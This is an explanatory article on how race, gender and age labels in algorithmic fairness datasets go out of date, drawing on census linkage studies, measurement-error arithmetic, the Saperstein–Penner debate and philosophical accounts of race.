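# Do race, gender, age and other identities change over time, and when must the labels in a fairness dataset be collected again?

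## What is a demographic label, and how can it go out of date?

A demographic label is a recorded statement that a person belongs to a group, for example that a job applicant is a woman or that a borrower is 40 or older. Employers, lenders and researchers need these labels to find out whether an algorithm treats groups differently. Most proposed methods for detecting or reducing discrimination by algorithms depend on them, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) note in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. Labels are also scarce, because European data protection law allows companies to collect data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions of consent, and most corporate legal teams advise against asking unless a law requires it. Anyone who already has labels therefore has good reason to keep using them, sometimes for years and sometimes on people in another country.

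### Fairness datasets and group gaps

A fairness dataset is a dataset with group labels, which researchers use to test an algorithm for unequal treatment or to try out ways of reducing it. It is usually a table with one row per person. Some columns describe the person (education, income, past debts), one holds the outcome the algorithm should predict, and one or more hold the group labels. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 such tables, ranging from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Nearly 60 percent came from the United States.

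Fairness researchers rely heavily on a few old datasets. Simson and colleagues name Adult, which contains US census records and was published in 1996; German Credit, which contains bank loans and was published in 1994; and COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants and their risk scores and was published by journalists in 2016. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were still the most common choices in the literature it surveyed.

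What the labels make possible is a simple calculation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection worked one through in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which puts into effect a city law on automated hiring tools. In the city's example a tool screens résumés and picks people for interview. Of 797 applicants labelled White it selects 412, and of 390 applicants labelled Black it selects 170. The selection rate of each group is the number selected divided by the number who applied:

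- White: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7 percent
- Black: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6 percent

The group gap is the difference between the two rates, here 8.1 percentage points. New York instead uses a ratio, dividing each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, which gives 0.84 for Black applicants. In the United States, a ratio under 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign, following guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination. That threshold is a rule of thumb and may not apply in Europe, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) caution in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of a Danish job portal.

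A tester can compute the same kind of gap for any rate. A common choice is the share of qualified people the tool wrongly rejects, which requires knowing both who was qualified and which group each person belongs to.

Every number in the calculation depends on the labels. Moving one selected applicant from the White group to the Black group changes all four counts. Applicants without a label are left out, and the city's example excludes 250 people because their sex or race was not recorded. The rule forbids employers to rely on an audit more than a year old, but its data requirements don't limit the age of the labels in it.

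This arithmetic works the same way for race as for gender. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, calls a dimension of identity such as race, gender or age an *axis*, and a category on it, such as women or Black people, a *group*. She observes that technical papers commonly introduce a protected attribute A, add "e.g., race or gender" in brackets, and never return to which one it is. This omission doesn't affect the formula, but it hides how the labels were obtained and how long they stay accurate.

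### Four kinds of label

There are several ways to fill in that column, and they can give the same person different labels. For example, an invented applicant, Ana Garcia, has a Black father, a Filipino mother and her husband's surname.

| Kind of label | How it comes about | Garcia's label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | She ticks boxes on the application form | Black and Asian, which the employer counts as "two or more races" |
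| Perceived | A recruiter watches her video interview | Black |
| Administrative | She left the question blank at her last job, and a clerk copied an answer from an older file | Asian |
| Inferred | A program estimates her group from her surname and address | Hispanic |

All of these procedures are common. Andrus and Villeneuve think self-reports are probably the most accurate, but self-reports also leave the most blanks because many people decline to answer. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the race a person would name in an open answer from the box the same person ticks on a form with fixed options. The form's set of permitted answers, its category list, therefore limits which labels can be recorded.

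An observer assigns perceived labels based on a person's appearance, voice or name. These labels are common in image datasets, where the people pictured usually can't be asked. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which added labels to a very large collection of web images, states that a picture can show a person's perceived gender but not their actual one. Some groups rarely appear in perceived labels. In FACET, another image dataset, human annotators labeled fewer than 1 percent of people "nonbinary".

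An administrative label is the one an institution has on file, and it may come from different sources for different people. Employers who report their workforce to the EEOC are supposed to let employees identify themselves, but EEOC's *Reporting by Race or Ethnicity* allows them to use employment records or an observer's judgment when an employee declines. The resulting count does not show which method was used for each person. According to Hanna and colleagues, police may take a person's race from the person, from state records or from an officer's impression, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that one individual's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

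Inferred labels are calculated from other data. The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname, home address and census statistics, so it can never produce a group that the census tables lack. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names in a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which stopped asking job seekers for their gender in September 2021. About 41 percent of the résumés in its database had a self-reported gender, the researchers inferred one for another 36 percent, and the rest had no label. The study covers recruiting from April 2023 to July 2025, so even the newest self-reports were about a year and a half old at the start of that period.

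For many people the different labels will agree. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) labelled 5,670 computer science professors using a mixture of names and perceived appearance. The labels matched the professors' own survey answers 92 percent of the time for race and 98 percent for gender. Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings to maximise agreement with the same survey.

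When the labels differ, no single one is correct for every purpose. If recruiters discriminate by what they see, the perceived label tracks the harm, and a test that uses self-reports can miss that harm. Hanna and colleagues match observed race to questions about discrimination and racial profiling, and the race people tick on a form to questions about population change and rates of illness. Ana Garcia's four labels are answers to four slightly different questions, and a reader who sees a single column headed "race" cannot tell which question was asked.

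### Wang's claim

Wang claims that labels on different demographic axes go out of date in different ways. In her summary table, she writes, "Age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, race usually does not change but is contextual." She concludes from this that, depending on the axis, researchers may have to collect group labels again for a new time or context.

She is a little more careful in the text than in the table, writing that gender "can" change and that race "arguably cannot transition" but may still be fluid. She bases this contrast on the sociologist Rogers Brubaker's argument that people understand gender identity as internal, while race spans generations and depends on ancestry. She then gives reasons why a race label may still not hold over time or in another country. Some people with parents of different races are changing how they identify. The US census has changed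 its categories, counting "Mulatto" as one from 1850 until 1920 and, after 1997, splitting Asians and Pacific Islanders into two groups. Racial boundaries also differ between countries, and skin colour predicts a person's recorded race differently across Latin America.

Wang discusses change over time in two paragraphs, as one of five differences between demographic axes. The others include the legal treatment of each axis and the kinds of harm that occur on it. She uses all five to argue that a method built for one axis needs an explicit justification before anyone applies it to another. Her most vivid example, which doesn't involve change over time, is a well-known test of stereotypes in language models. The test took the sentence that women should not be in the STEM fields and swapped in every other group, including Asians, although no such stereotype about Asians exists. She accepts that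 many methods do transfer, such as measuring gaps in wages.

The passage on fluidity only raises the issue, so it would be unfair to read it as a full theory. Wang gives no rates of change and no interval after which a label expires. The word "contextual" also covers different problems, since a race label can fail because the person moved to another country or because the tester needed a perceived label and had a self-reported one.

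### How labels go out of date

A label is out of date when it differs from what someone would record for the person now, in the setting where the label is used. The setting matters as much as the time, because a label collected last week can be out of date if it is used in another country. When the same person is recorded in different groups on two occasions, the difference is called a response change, whatever the reason for it. At least four different kinds of event can cause one.

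A label can go out of date because the person changes. Age is the clearest example. The main US law against age discrimination in employment protects workers aged 40 and over, so an applicant can be outside the protected group in one hiring round and inside it in the next. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), a framework for systems that make a series of decisions, attaches a time to each record of group membership and gives the example of a job applicant who ages before reapplying. Gender can change as well: an employee whom the personnel office recorded as a man may since have come out as a woman. Demographers have usually assumed that race and sex stay fixed through life and have measured them accordingly, which hides any change. Saperstein (2025), reviewing mostly American research in *Recognizing Identity Fluidity in Demographic Research*, finds that racial and gender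 identities can be about as fluid as sexual orientation, though how much of the recorded change in race is real is a separate question.

A label can also go out of date because the category list changes, even if the person does not. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the standards for federal statistics, merged the questions on race and ethnicity into one and made "Middle Eastern or North African" a category separate from White. The list now has seven minimum categories, which OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes as socio-political constructs and does not attempt to define biologically. A Lebanese American whom an employer recorded as White in 2023 belongs to a different group on the new list. The employer cannot identify her from the old column, because it did not record which White employees had Middle Eastern origins. Labels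 collected under the new list can still be matched to the old White category by combining "White" and "Middle Eastern or North African".

In March 2026 OMB gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans, and federal data collections have until September 28, 2029 to adopt the new list, according to the law firm Ogletree. Until then, two American datasets from the same month may well put the same people in different categories.

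A list of categories can also stop being maintained. New York's hiring rule takes its categories from a form called the EEO-1. Companies with at least 100 employees have used the form to report the sex and race of their workers every year since 1966, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. In December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to end that requirement, Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The city's definition of a group now refers to a report that the agency has decided to stop collecting.

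A label can go out of date even when the person and the list of categories stay the same, because the setting or the observer can change. Hanna and colleagues recount how the 1960 US census moved from having interviewers decide a person's race to asking people to identify themselves. Someone whom an interviewer had counted as White in 1950 could name another race in 1960 even if their own view of their race had not changed. Moving a dataset to another country has a similar effect on a larger scale. American race labels may be of little use for identifying who suffers discrimination in India, where Wang notes that caste is often the relevant category.

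Some labels were wrong from the start. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how the original documentation of German Credit, one of the two most popular fairness datasets, misreported what the codes in the file meant. The coding for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5 percent of the people borrowing from a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German. A corrected version came out in 2019, and swapping the two codes fixed that column. The column for sex could not be fixed, because the bank had combined sex and marital status into a single code. Contrary to what the documentation suggested, nobody can tell from that code whether a borrower was a man or a woman. Researchers still extracted "sex" from it and measured the gap between men and women for years after the correction.

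## How often does a recorded race change, and is the change real?

When the US government asks people their race a second time within ten years, six or seven in every hundred give a different answer. Researchers found this by matching each person's answers across two censuses or surveys. Ordinary statistics don't show these changes, because about as many people join a group as leave it. For most groups, the figures don't measure how fast race labels go out of date. Answers differ almost as often after a few months as after ten years, and some of the differences are errors on a form.

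### Linked records in the United States

The US Census Bureau assigns most people in its files an anonymous key, which it derives from details such as name and date of birth. Two records with the same key should belong to the same person. Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014), in *America’s Churning Races*, used the keys to join the 2000 census to the 2010 census. They started from 200 million matched people and discarded pairs that could produce a false change, such as answers from a neighbour, answers the bureau had filled in itself, and pairs whose sex or age did not agree. That left 161.7 million people, more than half the country. Of these, 9.8 million, or 6.1 percent, had a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. (Both censuses asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, so a person could be, for instance, Hispanic and White.)

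The figure for the whole country is probably higher. The matched data covered 64 percent of non-Hispanic White people but only 34 percent of Hispanic people who had chosen "Some Other Race", a group whose members often change their answer. Liebler and colleagues estimated a national figure of 8.3 percent by applying each group's rate of change to everyone in the 2000 census. They assumed that unmatched people change their answers at the same rate as matched people of the same group, sex and age.

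Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, extended the work into the 2010s by matching the 2010 census with the American Community Survey, a large sample survey that the bureau runs every year. They compared each person's census answer with their latest survey answer up to 2019. The main analysis leaves out 2020 because the survey's question and coding changed that year. Among 22.9 million adults, the answer had changed for 6.9 percent.

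These averages combine groups with very different retention rates. The table gives these rates, the share of people in each group who were in the same group on the later form. The first five groups exclude Hispanic people.

| Group on the earlier form | 2000 census to 2010 census (Liebler and colleagues) | 2010 census to 2010–2019 survey (Anders and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 98% | 98% |
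| Black | 96% | 93% |
| Asian | 95% | 86% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 69% | 66% |
| Two or more races | 42% | 35% |
| Hispanic and White | 71% | 77% |

The multiracial row understates the contrast between the studies, because someone who moved from "White and Asian" to "White and Black" counts as having left in the 2000 to 2010 column. In the other column, any combination of races counts as staying, yet only about a third stayed. Another 36 percent had changed to White only.

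The loss among Asian respondents is also odd, because 5 percent left the group between the two censuses but 14 percent left between the census and the survey, over a period that was no longer. Anders and colleagues suggest that the much smaller gap between the overall rates, 6.1 and 6.9 percent, may come from the bureau's newer version of the linking key or from people answering a survey differently from a census. If the survey also accounts for some of the loss among Asian respondents, the retention rate depends partly on which two forms a researcher compares.

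A group's membership can change a lot while its size barely changes. In the matched data, 1,045,627 people were recorded as American Indian and no other race in 2000, and 1,042,724 were in 2010. Between those years, 322,301 people left the group and 319,398 joined it, so comparing only the totals would miss almost all of the change.

Much of the change in recorded race among Hispanic respondents occurs because the race question had no Hispanic option, so many people who think of Hispanic as their race had to pick something else. Switches between "Hispanic and White" and "Hispanic and Some Other Race" made up 37 percent of all the changes that Liebler and colleagues counted. About 2.4 million people switched to White and 1.2 million switched to Some Other Race. A new line on the 2010 form, telling respondents that Hispanic origins are not races, may explain the imbalance. Treating all Hispanic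 people as one group removes most of the problem. Of everyone who was Hispanic on either form, 87 percent were Hispanic on both, compared with 48 percent for "Hispanic and White". Broadening the group doesn't help for American Indians. Including anyone who ticked American Indian along with another race lowers the overlap from 53 to 40 percent, because people who change their answer usually stop ticking American Indian altogether.

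Recorded race also changes more often among younger people and people with lower incomes. Liebler and colleagues found that children were overrepresented among people whose recorded race changed, probably in part because a parent filled in the form in 2000 and the grown child did so in 2010. Anders and colleagues found that recorded race changed more than twice as often for adults born in the 1980s as for those born in the 1920s, and that the rate of change was about 3 percent lower for each additional $10,000 of income.

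Smaller surveys that question the same people repeatedly give similar or higher rates. Anders and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of four data sources by Alexander Agadjanian, in which 5 to 12 percent of respondents changed the race they reported.

Chen and Li (2025), in *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, looked for changes in recorded race without tracking individuals. The number of immigrants who arrived in a given decade can only fall, as people die or leave, so if a racial category gains members from that decade's arrivals, people must have moved into it from other categories. Chen and Li sorted the arrivals of 1960 to 1999 into 46 categories and found that 27 grew between 2000 and 2021. The largest gain, roughly 21,000 people a year for each decade's arrivals, was among those who ticked White and also wrote in another race. This is weak evidence that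 immigrants changed how they saw themselves, because the method assumes the question stayed the same, and the 2020 revision of the question by itself moved many Hispanic White people into multiracial categories.

### England and Wales

British census forms ask for "ethnic group", with options such as Pakistani, Black Caribbean or White Irish. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* (Simpson, Jivraj and Warren, 2016) uses a 1 percent sample of everyone born on one of four dates each year, whose records the statistics office links between censuses. Of 419,455 people present in both 2001 and 2011, 4.0 percent had a different ethnic group recorded in 2011. That was double the rate for 1991 to 2001, partly because the minority groups, whose members change more, had grown.

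The ranking of groups resembles the American one. Retention was 99 percent for White British people, 97 percent for Bangladeshis, 92 percent for Pakistanis, 88 percent for Indians and between 81 and 83 percent for the two main Black groups. For the three named mixed groups it ranged from 57 to 76 percent. Of the people in the leftover category "any other", 12 percent were recorded there again. Simpson and colleagues found only one comparable study elsewhere, from Australia. By 2011, about 10 percent of the Indigenous population of 2006 had moved to a non-Indigenous category or given no answer, while people moving in the opposite direction added about 13 percent.

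Only 74 percent of people recorded as White Irish in 2001 kept that label in 2011, fewer than expected. Most of the others became White British, and a little over half of those had been born outside Ireland and Northern Ireland and described their national identity only as English, Scottish, Welsh or British. Simpson and colleagues suspect the layout of the 2001 form. It printed "British" and "Irish" on one row with a tick box between the two words, and some British people probably ticked the Irish box by accident. If so, their 2011 label corrects a mistake in the 2001 data.

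### Answers that differ within months

In American data, people's answers about race generally differ about as often over a few months as over ten years. If their identities drifted steadily, the answers ten years apart would differ much more often. Anders and colleagues found that some people gave different answers in the 2010 census and the 2010 American Community Survey. The Census Bureau also reinterviews a sample of households after each census to check its data. Liebler and colleagues report that race differed in the reinterview for 4 percent of people in 1990, 8 percent in 2000 and 6 percent in 2010, which is about as high as the rate for a whole decade.

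Each group also gave consistent answers at similar rates over a few months and over ten years. Liebler and colleagues cite a comparison of the 2000 census with another government survey from the same months, in which 99 percent of non-Hispanic White people, 95 percent of Black people and 73 percent of American Indians gave the same answer twice. The ten-year figures are 98, 96 and 69 percent. Of people who reported more than one race in the 2000 census, only about 40 percent did so again in a follow-up survey later that year.

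People can report a different race depending on where they are asked, even within a short time. In a national study of American adolescents in 1994 and 1995, also cited by Liebler and colleagues, 12 percent reported one race on a questionnaire at school and a different one at home.

Simpson and colleagues found the same in Britain. When a survey repeated the census question two to five months after the 2011 census, 5.3 percent of adults gave a different answer, more than the 4.0 percent whose answer changed between the 2001 and 2011 censuses. In the Labour Force Survey, which returns to the same households every quarter, the same people answered both the 2001 and 2011 versions of the question within a year. When answers were grouped into nine broad categories, 97.5 percent of people stayed in the same category, compared with 97.8 percent over the ten years between censuses.

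Simpson and colleagues reason that lasting changes of identity should pile up over time while slips and ambiguities should not. Since ten years produced no more disagreement than a few months, lasting change must be a small part of the total. They then estimated how much each cause contributed to the changes between 2001 and 2011:

| Why the recorded group changed | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| More than one answer suited the person | 38–53% |
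| The census office filled in a missing answer | 19% |
| The question had changed | 10–15% |
| A different member of the household filled in the form | 10–15% |
| The person's identity had changed | 5–10% |
| Errors in processing or coding | about 3% |

On these figures, between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the population changed their ethnic identity over the decade. Some rows of the table are more certain than others. The census office flags the answers it fills in, so the researchers could count those directly. They got the top row by subtracting everything else, and the 5 to 10 percent for identity is a judgment. The short-term surveys used interviewers while the census used paper forms, and interviewers got different answers. The 2011 follow-up recorded twice as many people of mixed ethnicity as the census had for the same sample. If both had used the same method, the short-term disagreement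 might have been lower, and more of the change over ten years could be real.

The top row describes people whose background fits several boxes. Someone with family origins in Britain and India could reasonably tick "White and Asian", "Indian" or one of the "other" options, and could choose differently each time without changing their mind. If a company asked all its employees about race again next month, it should therefore expect several percent of the labels to change, and possibly more than half of the multiracial ones.

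Institutional records agree with people's own answers even less often. English schools record each pupil's ethnicity, and when the statistics office matched 6.7 million school records from January 2011 to that spring's census, 13 percent of the children were in different categories in the two sources. Hospital records disagreed with what English cancer patients reported in only 4.9 percent of cases, mostly because the large majority of patients were White British. But hospitals had miscoded between 20 and 35 percent of patients who called themselves Indian, Pakistani, Black Caribbean or members of several other large minorities.

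### How much disagreement plain error produces

Even infrequent errors can produce rates like these. Suppose a trait has two possible values, such as Hispanic or not Hispanic, nobody ever changes, and each report has an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong. Two reports on the same person disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that only the earlier report is wrong is 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.9 percent, and the chance that only the later one is wrong is the same, so the reports disagree 5.8 percent of the time. In general, if the error rate is *e*, two reports disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is almost twice the error rate when *e* is small.

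Recording errors alone could produce the 6.1 percent rate of change that Liebler and colleagues observed if each census recorded about 3.1 percent of people wrongly. Two reports per person are not enough to distinguish this explanation from one in which every answer was correct and 6.1 percent of people changed.

Recording errors also make small groups look unstable. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 9,900 belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. Nobody's identity changes, but each survey mislabels 1 percent of each group. The first survey correctly records 99 members of the small group and mistakenly adds 99 people from the large one, so 198 people carry the small group's label. In the second survey, 98 of the 99 true members get that label again, but only one of the 99 people added by mistake does. The small group's retention rate is therefore 99 out of 198, or 50 percent,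 while the large group's is 99 percent. A low retention rate for a small group does not prove that its members' identities change, because most of the people who appear to leave may have been recorded in it by mistake.

Some of the American changes come from such errors, because the matching process sometimes joins the records of two different people. Liebler and colleagues expect this in 0.2 to 1.2 percent of cases. Even if the rate were 1.2 percent and each false match paired a person with a random American, false matches would account for only about one in thirteen of the changes.

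The changes are also more concentrated than random errors, which would spread people across the whole form. Of the 167,597 non-Hispanic people who stopped reporting "White and Black" between 2000 and 2010, 75 percent switched to only Black or only White. That pattern fits people with two reasonable answers much better than it fits careless ticking.

### What a third report adds

With three reports on each person, we can begin to distinguish error from lasting change. When a trait has only two categories and a person's answers are not all the same, either the first, the middle or the last answer differs from the other two.

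If nobody changes and errors are independent, the odd answer is equally likely to come first, in the middle or last, because a mistake is equally likely in each survey. With a 3 percent error rate, each position has a probability of 2.9 percent, or about 29 people in every 1,000.

When someone moves from group A to group B for good, their answers are A, B, B or A, A, B, depending on when they moved, so the odd answer is never in the middle. If 20 of the 1,000 people make such a move, half before the middle survey and half after it, the odd answer comes first for roughly 39 people, in the middle for 29 and last for 39. The middle count measures the error, so subtracting it from each of the others leaves 10 and 10, which add up to the 20 people who really moved.

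This test separates lasting changes from temporary ones, but it cannot show whether the temporary ones were mistakes. A person with one Black and one White parent might choose Black on one form, White on the next and Black again on the third, and mean it every time. The test would count the middle answer as an error. If someone chose between the two boxes as if at random, the answer that differed from the other two would fall in each position equally often, as it does with random mistakes.

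Comparing answers from three surveys can also suggest a lasting change where there was none. If a parent answers for a child on the first survey and the child answers the later two, any answer that differs from the others tends to be the first. A new list of categories introduced before the second survey has the same effect. In both cases the recorded label changes permanently, but the person's identity may have stayed the same.

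### The dispute over Saperstein and Penner

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth has up to 17 reports of race per person, while few datasets have more than two. It began in 1979 with 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22, who were interviewed every year at first and later every two years. Until 1998, the interviewer ended almost every visit by recording the respondent's race as Black, White or other, without special instructions. These are perceived labels, which the interviewers chose after hearing about the respondent's income, jobs and marriage.

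Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, found that 6 percent of the racial classifications they studied differed from the one in the previous survey. Over 19 years, 20 percent of respondents had at least one change. One respondent was classified as White sixteen times and Black once. Another was classified as Black five times and then as White in eleven of the next twelve surveys. A third was classified as White eight times, "other" five times and Black four times.

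Their larger claim is that a change in social position can change a person's recorded race. They compared people who had the same classification in the previous survey and looked at who was classified as Black or White in the next one. They measured this in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Having ever been poor lowered the odds of being seen as White by 30 percent, a prison term by 29 percent and long unemployment by 25 percent. Each also raised the odds of being seen as Black by around 40 percent.

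The respondents' own answers, from 1979 and 2002, followed a similar pattern. Long unemployment more than doubled the odds that a person would identify as Black in 2002, after adjusting for their 1979 answer. The effect of prison was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Saperstein and Penner concluded that race is a flexible propensity, and that a society's tendency to see successful people as White and unsuccessful people as Black maintains its racial inequality.

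They had considered interviewer error. Interviewers also recorded each respondent's gender, and the recorded gender changed from one survey to the next in only 0.27 percent of cases, far less often than race. They also argued that random mistakes would only make any link between race and social position harder to find.

Two groups of sociologists published objections in 2016. Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon simulated a population in which social position had no effect on race, added a 1.6 percent error to one of the two race measurements, and found large false effects of the same kind. They also blamed flawed racial categories for much of the inconsistency, including the change from a list of 28 national and ethnic origins in 1979 to a handful of races in 2002. Richard Alba and colleagues made a similar criticism. Both groups pointed to Hispanic respondents, whom interviewers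 could record only as White, Black or "other". Critics also objected that the analysis ignored the survey's weights, which correct for its deliberate oversampling of some groups. Saperstein and Penner had left the weights out on purpose because the weights treat each person's race as fixed. Their 20 percent therefore describes the sample, not the country.

The counts in Saperstein and Penner's own article partly support the point about Hispanic respondents. Of the 9,588 changes from one survey to the next, 84 percent were between White and "other", and 12 percent were between White and Black. When one interviewer recorded a person as "other", the next had a 45 percent chance of recording that person as White.

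In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, Gullickson used a simulation to work out why random mistakes in recording race create a false effect. He simulated 10,000 people, with 10 percent in a disadvantaged group that had 20 percent unemployment and the rest in an advantaged group that had 10 percent. Nobody changed race, but he recorded the race of 1 percent of people wrongly at each of two times. He repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

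The people who seem to switch are a random draw from everyone, so their unemployment rate is the general average, about 11 percent. Those who seem to have joined the disadvantaged group therefore have a slightly higher rate than people who stayed in the advantaged group, and those who seem to have left it have a much lower rate than people who stayed in it. From the records alone, unemployment would appear to push people into the disadvantaged group. In Gullickson's simulation, it appeared to raise the odds by about 50 percent on average, although the true effect was zero. Saperstein and Penner had expected random mistakes only to add noise, but the mistakes produced the pattern they were looking for.

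A false effect of that size is about as large as the effects Saperstein and Penner reported for interviewers' classifications. This doesn't prove that their results are an artefact, because Gullickson chose his unemployment rates and group sizes for illustration. Saperstein and Penner replied to Kramer's group that its simulation should have included errors in both race measurements. When they added errors to both, the false effects fell by about half, to well below most of the effects they had reported.

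A fixed-effects model avoids the problem by comparing each person only with the same person at other times, so differences between people who switch and people who stay don't affect the result. In Gullickson's simulation, this model correctly found no effect on average. Saperstein and Penner had run such models in 2012 and reported that several of their social measures still predicted race. Those results are better evidence for their claim than the headline odds, and Gullickson and Kramer's group both recommend the method for later work.

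One-off slips can explain only some of the changes in the interviewers' records. A slip would usually leave a single odd classification in an otherwise steady record, but only a third of the 2,588 people with any change had a record like that. About 14 percent of the sample had two or more discrepant classifications.

Uniform random error could not have produced that many repeat cases. If every classification had the same 1.3 percent chance of being odd, one person in five would have at least one odd entry over 17 surveys. Only about a tenth of those people would have two or more, and almost nobody would have five. In the survey, two-thirds of the people with an odd entry had two or more, and 30 percent had five or more. The changes are therefore concentrated among certain people whom interviewers found hard to classify, which is compatible with both sides' accounts.

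Researchers still disagree about whether inconsistency caused by a bad set of options counts as error. Kramer's group thinks it does. Gullickson replies that race, unlike years of schooling, has no objectively correct value, so the only possible mistake is to record something other than what the person meant at that moment. He argues that if losing a job makes interviewers more likely to classify a Hispanic man as "other" rather than White, researchers have learned something about race, however crude the form. Whether a person has a true race that a record could get wrong is a philosophical question that more rounds of interviews won't answer.

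For someone who has old labels, the size of the effect may matter more than its cause. Among people whom the previous interviewer had recorded as White and who had never been out of work for long, the next interviewer also recorded 96 percent of those who kept their jobs as White. For those who had just been out of work for more than four months, the figure was 95 percent.

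## Can a person's race change, or only its classification?

Calling a changed race record an error assumes that the person had a race the record could get wrong. Philosophers disagree about what determines a person's race. Some point to ancestry, some to how people classify race where the person lives, and some give weight to the person's own sense of who they are. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks races are biological kinds. Philosophers argue about what race is, given that people invented it, and who may change a person's race.

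The disagreement affects labels mainly when someone moves to another country. In the United States today, most people keep the same race for life whether race is defined by ancestry or by local practice, because the American practice is to go by ancestry.

### Race as ancestry

Wang took her contrast between inward gender and inherited race from Brubaker's 2016 book *Trans*. According to *Gender Boundaries Race Boundaries*, a review in La Vie des idées, Brubaker asks why Americans accept transgender people but not "transracial" people, which in this debate means people who identify with a race to which they have no recent ancestral ties. His answer describes American attitudes, so it is good evidence that other people will reject an announced change of race, but weaker evidence that nobody's race can change.

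The best argument that race is fixed is that people can change their bodies with hormones or surgery, but they can't change who their grandparents were. If ancestry determines race, a person can't change their race.

In *How We Divide the World*, the philosopher Michael Root (2000) traces the American rule that ancestry decides a person's race to two beliefs. The first, which is true, is that biological parents pass their genes to their children and adoptive parents don't. The second, which is false, is that people of different races have different race genes. Without the false belief, the true one gives no reason to base a person's race on their biological parents in particular.

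Someone can hold that ancestry determines race without believing that race is biological. Charles Mills (2000), in *But What Are You Really?*, lists seven things that might determine a person's race: appearance, ancestry, public awareness of that ancestry, the person's own awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. He wrote elsewhere that ancestry outranks the others in the United States simply because Americans agree to classify people by it.

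This version is much more plausible, but it gives up the claim that race is permanent, since people can change an agreement. The United States changed its rule for recording race in birth statistics in 1989. Until then, Root notes, a baby with one White parent took the race of the other parent, and from 1989 every baby took the race of its mother. Two brothers with the same White mother and Black father, one born in 1988 and the other in 1990, were therefore officially Black and White respectively.

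### Race as local practice

Root bases his whole account on agreements of this kind. He argues that racial categories are both invented and real, much like crimes. Nobody could steal before people established property and passed laws, but thefts now happen and can be counted. Race is more real than a zip code because people enforce race, and they enforce nothing comparable on the residents of a zip code. Only 1.3 percent of American lawyers were Black in 1970, which he attributes to norms that led law schools and employers to prefer White applicants.

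So, in his phrase, "race does not travel." A person belongs to a race in a place only if people there use that race to divide themselves. Socrates had no race in Athens, though he would be a White man in Minnesota. Some men who are Black in New Orleans would be White in Brazil. Athens lacked the category, whereas Brazil has similarly named categories but applies them by different rules. The Brazilian case causes more trouble in a dataset because the old label still looks right.

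None of this lets individuals choose their race. Root points out that an immigrant can become an American citizen, but a Black American cannot convert to being White. Someone who hides her ancestry passes as White without being White. Americans could create a procedure for changing race, with a course of study like the one for citizenship, but he thinks race would then be indistinguishable from ethnicity.

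Ron Mallon (2004), in *Passing, Traveling and Reality*, identified a difficulty in holding both that people can pass as another race and that race exists only in particular societies. Suppose a woman with Black parents lives as White in Georgia and nobody finds out. To say that she is passing, one needs a definition on which she is still Black, such as having the ancestry that American rules class as Black. But that definition could also sort people in ancient Athens, so race would not be limited to particular societies. Defining race by how people are treated keeps it local, but then the woman has become White and isn't passing.

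One solution is to treat race as a status, like citizenship, that local institutions confer whether or not anyone notices. Mallon accepts that this handles both passing and travelling, but objects that it can't account for the reality of race. For example, a status that nobody ever noticed could hardly explain how life went for the woman in Georgia.

Mallon concludes that no single definition of "race" does everything philosophers want it to do. He also thinks this matters less than it seems, because sceptics, who deny that races exist, and constructionists, who think societies create them, agree about most of the underlying facts. In a 2006 article he went on to argue that the remaining dispute is about how people ought to use racial words.

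Root partly concedes the point. He writes that differences in health and income follow perceived race, and that anyone interested only in those differences could ignore the distinction between being Black and being taken for Black. But he needs the distinction to explain how a rule can be misapplied. Under segregation, a conductor who enforced a rule about Black passengers on a White man he took for Black had made a mistake, even by segregationists' standards. Root's account also needs a way to decide how large a "place" is, because Americans don't all divide people the same way. Many treat Hispanic as a race, although the federal standard of 2000 did not.

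### Changing race by choice

In June 2015 Rachel Dolezal resigned as head of the Spokane, Washington chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after the public learned that her parents were White. She had lived as a Black woman for years. That same month Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, appeared on the cover of *Vanity Fair*. Brubaker's *Trans* recounts that the hashtag #transracial was trending on Twitter within hours of the Dolezal story.

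The philosopher Rebecca Tuvel (2017) argues in *In Defense of Transracialism* that the case for accepting gender transition also supports accepting racial transition. She starts from the claim that it is generally wrong to block people from an identity they wish to assume, as a rabbi would if he turned away a committed convert. Many people now accept gender transition on this ground. Tuvel argues that their acceptance should not depend on biology, because withdrawing it would be wrong even if scientists showed that sex determines no particular psychology. She adds that race has no genetic core that a change would violate. She concludes that, unless someone can point to a relevant difference, a person who sincerely identifies with another race, strongly enough to seek a transition, deserves the same acceptance.

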